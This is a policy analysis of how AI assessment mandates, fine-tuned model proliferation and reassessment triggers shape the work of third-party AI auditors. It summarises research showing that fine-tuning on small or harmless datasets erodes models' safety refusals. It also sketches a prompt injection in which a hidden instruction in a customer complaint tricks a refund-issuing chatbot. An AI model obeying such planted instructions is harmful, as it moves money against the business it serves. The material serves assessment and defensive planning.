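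The duty may not bring in much money either. If ten developers qualified and each bought something like an AAL-1 audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $300,000 to $600,000, they would spend $3 million to $6 million a year in total, less than a tenth of what donors recently committed to METR. The number of developers is an assumption, and an Illinois audit isn't the same as an AAL-1 audit, but a narrow mandate wouldn't support a large profession by itself.

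The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring tests of the models themselves. Companies choose whether to sign, and signatories use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, allows a signatory to go without an independent evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The search could be, for instance, a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory whose search fails must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

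This second exception is reasonable, because a company can't hire assessors when none are available. But it also weakens the duty most when assessors are scarce, which is when the field most needs the work.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI show that passing a law does not guarantee demand for assessment. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, only days before the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months and the rules for regulated products by a year. An assessment firm that had hired staff for August 2026 would have had to pay them while it waited. The delay had a limited effect on third-party work, however, because the AI Act lets providers assess themselves for most of the listed uses. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some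 biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already required outside approval.

### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create much more work for assessors than SB 315, but it is too early for them to hire in anticipation of it. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As introduced, it would require an annual compliance audit from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

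The bill as introduced would also have overridden SB 315 and similar state laws. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published a new outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would reportedly add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

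If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The government might also do the assessments itself. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer has introduced a bill that would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days. He argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews.

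### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a mandate can exist for years without producing many audits. The law requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

In *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer can keep a person nominally in charge, conclude that it needs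 no audit and publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that uses no such tool or one that is ignoring the law.

An employer that commissioned an audit also had a reason to hide it, because a published disparity might help a rejected candidate sue. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day can count as a separate violation, but this raises the penalty only if someone checks compliance.

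The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found little of it. The responsible city department relied mostly on complaints and had received two. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, which makes it hard for them to complain. The department also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

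The audits that did take place also had problems. For *Auditing Work*, also from 2024, Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked within the system. They concluded that the law did not properly define the tools or an independent auditor, and that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. An employer could keep using a tool that had a bad result, because Local Law 144 required only that the result be public.

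### Do mandates produce box-ticking?

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. By contrast, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries that companies will test their models for show and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

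O'Shaughnessy is probably right about how reluctant companies behave. But the companies that now invite assessors in are the most willing to listen, so it isn't fair to compare their audits with audits done under a mandate. A company that would do only the minimum under a mandate would most likely do nothing without one. The objection is stronger where a mandate leads the better companies to accept less thorough assessments. For example, a developer that had been paying for a four-month examination might replace it with a cheaper compliance audit and tell the public that it has met the legal standard.

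Guaranteed demand can also corrupt the assessors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. The agencies had plenty of customers but could lose them to more generous competitors. A mandate that lets developers choose their own auditors gives those auditors the same incentive to be lenient, so it needs rules on competence and independence from the start.

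Illinois's law avoids some of New York's mistakes. Computing power and revenue determine which developers it covers, so a company has much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply. The state's attorney general will receive every audit report and can notice when one is missing. The fines are also much larger, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even so, $1 million is only about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost, and at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

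Illinois has done less about weak standards. The FRONTIER Act goes further, because the verification organisation would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough as well as whether the developer followed its own framework. But the bill treats safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can settle this, and a developer will always be able to list many benefits. A legislature could make the standard firmer by naming the dangers that every assessment must cover, setting a minimum testing period, and requiring a reassessment when the model changes substantially.

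Illinois's first reports, due from 2028, will give some evidence of how much a compliance audit can achieve. If none lists any deviations, the standard is probably too easy to meet or the auditors are too lenient.

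## How fine-tuning and modification add to the workload

Illinois's audit law and the EU's Code of Practice cover only a small number of large developers, but almost anyone can make a new model by modifying an existing one. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, and a substantial share of them are modified versions of a few popular base models. Assessors could never test them all, and most don't need testing, because hardly anyone downloads them. But a good result for a base model is weak evidence of how a modified version will behave, so assessors can't safely ignore the versions that people do use.

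### Ways to change a model

| Change | What happens to the weights | Main cost | Who typically does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Further training can alter every weight | The most computing power and memory; large models need many specialised chips | Companies and research groups |
| LoRA and other adapters | Training adds a small set of weights and leaves the originals alone | A small fraction of full fine-tuning | Almost anyone, including hobbyists |
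| Merging | Arithmetic combines the weights of two or more models, with no new training | Very little | Mostly hobbyists and researchers |
| Compression | Software stores the weights less precisely or removes some | Little compared with training | Specialist groups and chip makers |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning through a developer's service | The customer supplies tasks and a way to score answers, and the developer trains a private version | The developer's fee, plus the work of designing good tasks and scoring | Businesses that use closed models |

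LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is cheap because it trains few numbers. Suppose one layer of a model stores its weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 grid, W, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B (4,096 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 4,096 columns), which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of corrections the same size as W, so the modified layer uses W + BA. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment that retrained a model with 70 billion weights with LoRA for under $200 of computing.

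Quantization, the usual form of compression, rounds each weight so it takes up less space. A model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 13.5 at four bits, small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a fast-growing layer of organisations, between the original developers and the users, that specialise in compressing, fine-tuning and repackaging the major base models. Chip makers do this too. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models in 2026, many of them adapted to run well on the company's own chips.

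People also modify models that someone else has already modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reconstructs family trees from the links that uploaders record. One tree begins with a model from IBM and contains 146 others. Developers made 18 of these directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, were modified further. Some other families run to nearly 40 generations. When an assessor examines a model deep in such a family, the nearest tested model may be many modifications away.

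### How many modified models there are

The number of models on Hugging Face has grown quickly, from over 300,000 in August 2023 (*Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2023) to 555,755 in March 2024 (*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, 2024) and 3,192,960 by late October 2026 (Hugging Face's *Models* page). The latest figure is 72% higher than the one in the 2025 study.

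These totals include both original and modified models. When Laufer and colleagues compared licences, they found 320,065 links between a model and another made from it, so several hundred thousand of their 1.86 million models were probably modified versions. The true number is likely higher, since they could only use links that uploaders had recorded.

The best recent figures are for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By 30 November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). By comparison, METR published at least ten assessments in the first eleven months of 2026.

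Other counts are much higher. Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). Different counting rules may explain much of the gap. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* reports that in March Hugging Face had found over 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base, but more than 200,000 repositories labelled with its name. A repository is a folder of published files, and one model may appear in several repositories in different formats.

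Hugging Face gained about two million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to a widely reported figure. The number of public models grew by only about 760,000 in that time, from 2.43 million at the start of the year, so most of the new repositories were presumably datasets, apps and other files.

### How many of them people use

Most uploaded models are rarely downloaded. Hugging Face found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. In its earlier spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half, and it isn't clear why the two figures differ so much. On either figure, assessors have much less work than the number of uploads suggests. But 1.5% of nearly three million models is still about 44,000, far more than assessors could examine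 closely.

Downloads are concentrated even among popular models. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman looked at the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026. The top 100 received 53.4% of the group's downloads, and the top 500 received 79.1%. The most-downloaded model, with 255 million downloads, was a small one that turns sentences into lists of numbers, which search software uses to find passages with similar meanings. Despite its popularity, it doesn't need months of testing for whether it can help someone build a weapon.

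Downloads are a poor measure of danger. Among models whose size was known to Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights had received 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion just 1%. An assessor who ranked models by downloads alone would spend most of their time on small ones and might never reach the most capable. It makes more sense to use capability to decide which models could do serious harm, then downloads to decide which of those to examine first.

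Downloads don't measure use very well either. Diario TI explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one automated system can generate many downloads, and a download doesn't show that anyone put the model into a product. Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

Even so, some modified models are popular. On the October page, a compressed version of a recent DeepSeek model had 1.38 million downloads, compared with 117,000 for the original. A modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with "uncensored" in its name, had 1.73 million, compared with 7.52 million for the original. These models came from Hugging Face's list of trending models, so they aren't typical. But an assessor who tested only the official releases would have missed versions with more than a million downloads each.

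All these figures leave out private models. According to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, hackers who broke into Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for its customers, accessed some customers' unfinished weights. Such models exist, but there seem to be no published figures on how many businesses fine-tune privately, either through companies like Fireworks or through closed developers' services. This gap may be bigger than any error in the public counts, because businesses have little reason to publish a model trained on their own data. A regulator could ask the providers for totals without asking to see the models.

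### Why a base model's assessment doesn't carry over

The weights that help a model refuse dangerous requests are mixed in with those that help it do everything else, so training a model to write better insurance letters can also change what it refuses. The original developer may also have relied on filters outside the model, which don't come with a copy of the weights.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless data, could weaken a model's safety training. That work is now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's, but later experiments have found the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two older open-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, became more likely to comply with harmful requests after being trained on ordinary collections of school maths problems, film reviews and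 computer code.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested how full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples affects the safety of Llama 3 models. Afterward, a standard model complied with 75.4% of harmful test requests. Two versions with the researchers' own safety training went from complying with none to complying with 85.7% and 59.6%. The models' other recently learned skills, such as answering science questions, declined much less, so someone who checked only whether a fine-tuned model was still useful might not notice that it had become less safe.

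*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples are also hard to screen for. A filter can catch training data full of violent instructions, but it has no obvious basis for rejecting a cooking recipe. A customer may weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to, and the fine-tuning provider may see nothing suspicious in the data.

These experiments show what fine-tuning can do, but the researchers made the modified models themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had published. They ran 15 sets of tests, with 12,538 prompts in all, on small models from two families and compared each modified model with the official version. The scores covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability.

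In the family based on Llama-3.2-1B, the eight modified models scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average. But one of the eight is the raw model from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, which isn't a fine-tune of the official version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and the loss on cyber misuse falls from 4.8 points to 0.6. In the other family, based on a Qwen model, safety didn't fall on average, but the models refused more harmless requests.

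These losses are much smaller than those in the laboratory. The two studies used different scales, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that assessors shouldn't assume every fine-tuned model is dangerous. Individual models also varied widely around the average. Among the seven Llama models, one was 6.2 points safer than the official version and another was 14.2 points less safe. Oddly, a model deliberately altered to refuse less was only 1.9 points less safe, so the scores may not capture real behaviour well in models this small. Given this variation, an assessor can't reliably estimate a fine-tuned model's score by subtracting three points from the base model's.

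The sample has other weaknesses. Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand and favoured those with good documentation, whose developers may be more careful. They also deliberately included some unsafe models, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of a large random sample. One would be well worth funding because it would show how often a popular modified model is much worse than its base, which matters more for planning than the average difference.

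Compression may be less of a concern, since it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. A base model's results should usually be a better guide to a compressed copy than to a fine-tuned one. These studies don't establish how much better, which would be worth checking given how many people download compressed copies.

It is often hard to find out what a modifier did. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the page that describes a model on Hugging Face. Modified models usually had one, but their cards were on average about half as long as the parent's, and around 30% of them contained wording that suggested software had written them. Licences also changed in about 15% of the cases they recorded, most often from restrictive terms to looser ones. So even if a developer forbids certain uses of its model, people who download a modified version may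 never see the restriction.

Some methods can limit the loss of safety from fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* treats this loss as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help a model keep old skills while it learns new ones. Han and Takahashi made a small add-on from the official Llama model and attached it to the modified ones, which raised their average safety score by about 8.5 points. On the Qwen models, safety gains came with more needless refusals or a greater loss of general ability. These repairs could help many models at once, but each repaired model is a new modified model, and someone still has to check that the repair worked.

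### When the weights stay the same

Fine-tuning may become less important. Businesses have often fine-tuned a model to teach it their house style or the facts of their trade, but a good enough model can learn both from a few pages of instructions and a search tool. If this continues, businesses will change a model's weights less often and will instead change its instructions, its tools, its memory of earlier work, and the agent software that lets it carry out a task in many steps.

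This seems plausible for many ordinary business uses, but the evidence is thin. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* mentions a move from comparing models to comparing whole systems, which fits the argument but doesn't measure how many people still fine-tune. The number of new Qwen-based models was steady through the first seven months of 2026, so public modification wasn't slowing down. But these counts include compressed copies and hobby projects, and private modification by companies may be following a different trend.

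Less fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily mean less work for assessors. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' questions from a manual, then also lets it look up orders and issue refunds. The weights haven't changed, so any test of the model alone will give the same result. But a customer can now hide an instruction in a complaint and perhaps trick the model into issuing refunds it shouldn't.

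To test this, an assessor needs a copy of the shop's system with invented customers and fake money. The assessor has to run whole tasks repeatedly, plant misleading messages, and check what the system did as well as what it wrote. If the system keeps a memory, a message from last week may affect a refund today, so short separate tests aren't enough. The assessor should also look at the ordinary software around the model, because a firm limit of £20 on automatic refunds could protect the shop even if the model is easy to fool.

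Toh and Jain rank systems from 0 to 4 by how much freedom they have. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools, but a person confirms each use. A level 2 system carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints, and a level 3 system works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own setup. Two systems built on the same model can be at opposite ends of this scale, so a mistake that is harmless in one may be disastrous in the other.

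Modification also makes systems harder to count. Three models, four sets of instructions and five sets of tools make 60 possible combinations, and a company can switch from one to another in an afternoon without publishing anything. Assessors can save some effort by reusing results for parts that haven't changed, but only if the company records which model, instructions and tools it used and when. Without that record, assessors may be unable to tell what an earlier assessment covered or whether the system has changed enough to need a new one.

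### Closed and open-weight models

Anyone who wants to fine-tune a closed model must go through the developer's service, so the developer can count every modified version, test each one automatically and withdraw those that cause trouble. Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can still weaken a closed model's protections, but the developer has a chance to notice. The assessor's work is also more manageable, because an assessor could ask for the full list of versions and examine a sample, with more attention to heavily used versions and those with powerful tools. But the assessor depends on the developer's cooperation and can't see changes the developer chooses not to mention.

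Assessors can test an open-weight model for as long as they like, without the developer's permission, but nobody knows how many private copies exist or what people have done to them. If an assessor finds a serious flaw, the original developer can publish a better version but can't replace the old one on other people's computers. Toh and Jain therefore conclude that developers shouldn't publish the weights of the most capable models. The benefits of open models for research and competition may justify publishing the weights anyway, but the assessment work would still have no natural limit.

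Many open-weight models may be built on a base model that has not been independently assessed. Of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026, most were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻. Yet as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before release. The few base models that most people build on are probably the most useful place to start. Assessors could fine-tune these under secure conditions to see how well the safeguards hold up. This wouldn't show that any particular modified version is safe, but it would give some idea of what to expect from the modified versions, of which Qwen alone has more than 170,000.

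## Deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment

Assessors can't re-examine every modified model, so someone has to decide which changes require a new assessment. A re-assessment trigger is a stated change or event after which an earlier assessment no longer counts. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors have thresholds for how large a discrepancy must be before it matters, but that there is no agreed threshold for how much an AI model's capabilities must change before it needs a new certificate. Several rules already exist, but they lead to different decisions even in simple cases.

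Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. An assessor tests the chatbot before launch and finds that it keeps customers' details private and refuses dangerous requests. In March, the shop fine-tunes the model on 20,000 old customer conversations to make it sound more like the shop's staff. In June, the shop connects the chatbot to its payment system so it can issue refunds without staff approval. After each change, the shop has to decide whether it can still rely on the assessor's findings.

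### A procedure for each change

The shop can deal with any change in four steps.

1. Record what changed, when, and who approved it. The record should include a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code that a program calculates from the file. If anyone alters the weights, the code will be different.
2. Compare the record with the conditions on which the earlier assessment rested, such as the version of the model, the tools it could use and the filters around it.
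3. Run a short check by giving the old and new versions the same few hundred test questions and comparing the answers.
4. Choose no action, a partial assessment or a full one.

Changes that don't involve the model are easy to forget in the first step. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests a list of possible changes that works well as a checklist. It covers the model, the system around it (tools, data sources and instructions), the safeguards, and the people responsible. If the shop loosens a filter, or its staff stop reading a weekly sample of the chats, that belongs in the record too.

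The short check would probably miss the June change, because the new risk comes from the refund tool and not from the weights. Any new tool or permission should therefore lead to at least a partial assessment, whatever the short check finds.

The assessor can reasonably do nothing when all the earlier conditions still hold, or when the short check can test the only change well and shows no meaningful difference. A partial assessment makes sense when the assessor can isolate what changed. For the refunds, the assessor could test the payment system thoroughly and reuse the earlier finding on dangerous requests. A full assessment is necessary if the shop switches to a different base model, the short check shows changes in many kinds of behaviour, or nobody can work out what changed.

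Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, a manufacturer that modifies a product needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This is a precedent for partial assessments, but it is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model than to a machine. After fine-tuning, the shop should therefore assume that any behaviour might have changed until the short check suggests otherwise.

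The EU's Code of Practice sets out a similar sequence for developers of the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory chooses trigger points in advance, based on factors such as time, training compute, user access or what the model can act on. At each point, it runs lighter tests, which may be automated. Depending on the results, it then broadens the assessment or repeats the full process.

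### The one-third compute rule

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the model's "provider", usually the company that developed it. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

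Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. If the original developer trained the shop's model on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

- Original training: 6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- One-third threshold: about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP
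- The shop's fine-tuning, with 1,000 tokens per conversation and three passes through the data: 6 × 27 billion × 60 million ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The shop has used about 0.0004% of the original compute. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, about 83,000 times as many as it did.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't. The second figure would apply to the shop. It is 24 times lower than the shop's real threshold, but the shop would still be about 3,400 times below it. Fallback thresholds will usually be stricter, because most models in each class used more compute than the minimum for that class. A company planning a very large modification therefore has a good reason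 to find out the original figure. The 10²⁵ figure may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

A compute threshold appeals to regulators because it is easy to apply. A company can calculate its compute before training, without running tests or hiring an expert. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson described a related compute criterion, used to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, as fairly straightforward. A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

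But the amount of compute used in training is a poor guide to what the model learned. Training on the 100 harmless examples that undid most of the Llama models' refusals took very little compute. A company could also use a third of the original compute to teach a model several new languages without making it much more dangerous. The rule doesn't cover added tools either, since connecting a model to a payment system involves no training. And if each modifier counts only its own work, ten companies could modify the same model in turn, each using 10% of the original compute, without any of them crossing the threshold.

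The Commission designed the rule mainly to settle who has to do the paperwork, and it is reasonable for that purpose. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present and describes the rule as forward-looking. A modifier that crosses it has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the modifier takes on the much heavier duties for such models. A modification below the threshold may still need new testing.

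It isn't entirely clear whether someone who strips out a model's safeguards using little compute becomes a provider. The guidelines call the compute figure "indicative", and such a change could significantly alter systemic risk. Yet the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Most businesses will probably consider only the compute figure.

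According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, further training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much compute it uses. The Code's trigger points partly fill this gap for developers of the most capable models.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lets a signatory skip outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that meeting this standard depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the signatory also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for such a model.

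Comparing the new model with the old one on benchmarks is a sensible way to save assessors' time, and it comes closer to measuring risk than the compute rule does. If a developer releases a slightly faster version of a model that outside assessors have already examined, the assessors can learn more by testing something new. However, the developer makes the comparison itself and benefits if the two models look alike. Benchmarks may also miss the behaviour that changed.

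Small changes can also add up. If a developer compares each version with the one before it and accepts a one-point drop on a safety test each time, the score will have fallen ten points after ten updates. To avoid this, the developer should compare every new version with the last one that third-party assessors tested.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes together with the device. The application contains a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will carry out and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

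The EU's rules for high-risk AI are similar. Schnurr explains that they require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after release can therefore change without a new assessment if the provider described the changes beforehand and the first assessment covered them.

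It isn't always obvious whether a changed system needs a new assessment. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system for ranking job applicants, then starts using it to choose staff for promotion and to analyse applicants' videos. That is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer needs a new assessment if it retrains the system on the past year's applications, lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or receives an update that replaces the underlying general-purpose model. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidance on such questions.

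The furniture shop could write its own plan to retrain the chatbot every month on the same kind of conversations, run 500 fixed tests, and keep the old version if the new one does worse. The assessor would review the plan once and then only need to check the records from time to time. This may save more expert time than any other rule when updates are frequent and predictable.

The main danger is that companies will write very broad plans. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how much the first assessment covers, because this determines who has to reassess what later. An assessor should reject a vague entry such as "improvements to functionality" unless it has clear limits and a test.

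Even a good plan can overlook effects on other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate the risk of an operation and another to warn staff when a patient's condition gets worse afterwards. The second system uses the first one's risk scores to set the sensitivity of its alarms. An approved update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system was tested with the old scores, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A plan should therefore require the provider to warn everyone whose system uses the updated system's output.

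### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose attaching validity conditions to audit findings. The auditor would state what each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. The company would keep a current record of these conditions, and if one changed materially, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until the auditor reviewed it.

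The EU guidelines already use this idea in one situation. The developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model doesn't have systemic risk. If the European Commission agrees, the developer is exempt from the extra duties but must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. This relies on the developer to notice and report the change. Automatic monitoring would be a useful backstop, at least for things software can check, such as the fingerprint of the weights or the list of connected tools.

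An auditor has to word the certificate's conditions carefully. The shop's certificate will lapse whenever someone corrects the opening hours if it depends on the exact instructions given to the chatbot, but it may never lapse if the only condition is that the chatbot remains a customer-service tool. A more useful condition would be that the chatbot can read customers' orders but cannot change them or move money.

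Some findings should also expire after a fixed time. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that safeguards may need updating even when a model's capabilities haven't changed, because attackers find new methods and people build better software around the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest different schedules for different subjects. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year and examine releases and serious incidents as they happen, while software continuously monitors the model's behaviour and settings.

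### What each rule does with the shop's two changes

The furniture shop could use the tests in these rules, although none of the rules was written with it in mind and some don't legally apply to it.

| Rule | Fine-tuning in March | Access to payments in June |
|---|---|---|
| One-third compute rule | Far below the threshold | No training, so nothing to count |
| "Similarly safe or safer" | Applies only to the Code's signatories; a similar comparison might reveal weaker refusals | Benchmark scores would probably stay the same, so the shop would have to compare the tools as well |
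| EU high-risk rules | Ordinary customer service is not a listed use | Issuing refunds is not a listed use |
| Change plan approved in advance | Allowed if the plan covers this kind of data and the new version passes the tests | Outside the plan, unless it set out limits and tests for refunds |
| Validity conditions | The finding lapses if it depends on the weights | The finding lapses if it depends on the tools |

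Neither change would require a new assessment under the two EU legal tests. A change plan or validity conditions could require one for both, but the shop would adopt these only by choice or if a customer, insurer or bank insisted. The shop would still have some legal duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company offering a customer-facing chatbot under its own brand becomes the provider of the AI system. Under the AI Act, it must also tell users that they are dealing with AI.

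A change that looks smaller could have a much bigger legal effect. If the shop also lets the chatbot decide which customers may pay in instalments, it might have to meet all the duties of a high-risk provider, even if it changed only a few lines of instructions. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists assessing creditworthiness among the high-risk uses. Here the legal duties depend more on what the chatbot decides about a person than on how easily someone could trick it.

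### When the modifier is small or anonymous

The company that makes a change is usually the best one to record it, but it may not be able to pay for a new assessment. The original developer could help by publishing its safety tests with the model, so that a small business can run the short check itself. If the business fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer can run the same check on every customer's version automatically. The EU guidelines say that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or the customer made the modification.

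An anonymous modifier is harder to deal with. Under the guidelines, whoever develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face is its provider, not the site. But a regulator can't do much with this rule if the uploader is known only by a username. A hobbyist may also fall outside the rules, which apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

It is most practical to make the first identifiable business that puts the model into a product responsible. The guidelines already do something similar when a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company brings the model there inside its own system, because that company becomes the model's provider. If our furniture shop had downloaded an anonymous fine-tune, it would have to treat the model as untested, run the checks itself, or choose a version from someone it could contact. The shop chose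 the model and knows what the chatbot is allowed to do, so it should be responsible even if that might seem unfair.

Responsibility is less clear when an AI agent starts a task nobody assigned it. Schnurr gives the example of a general-purpose agent, connected to a company's systems, that begins contributing to high-risk decisions on its own. The current EU rules fit this case badly because they assume that someone deliberately chose the system's purpose. Until there is better guidance, the company that gave the agent access should probably be responsible for recording and limiting what it can do.

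### Too many triggers, or too few

If every change triggers an assessment, assessors will spend most of their time confirming that nothing important changed. Suppose companies submit 1,000 changed systems a month and the short check flags 5% of them for a partial assessment. If each assessment takes 120 expert hours, about the same as METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, the total is 6,000 hours a month, which would require about 37 full-time specialists. If the check flags 1%, seven or eight specialists can do the work. But a check that flags fewer systems will generally miss more real problems, so the check should be most sensitive for systems that could do serious harm.

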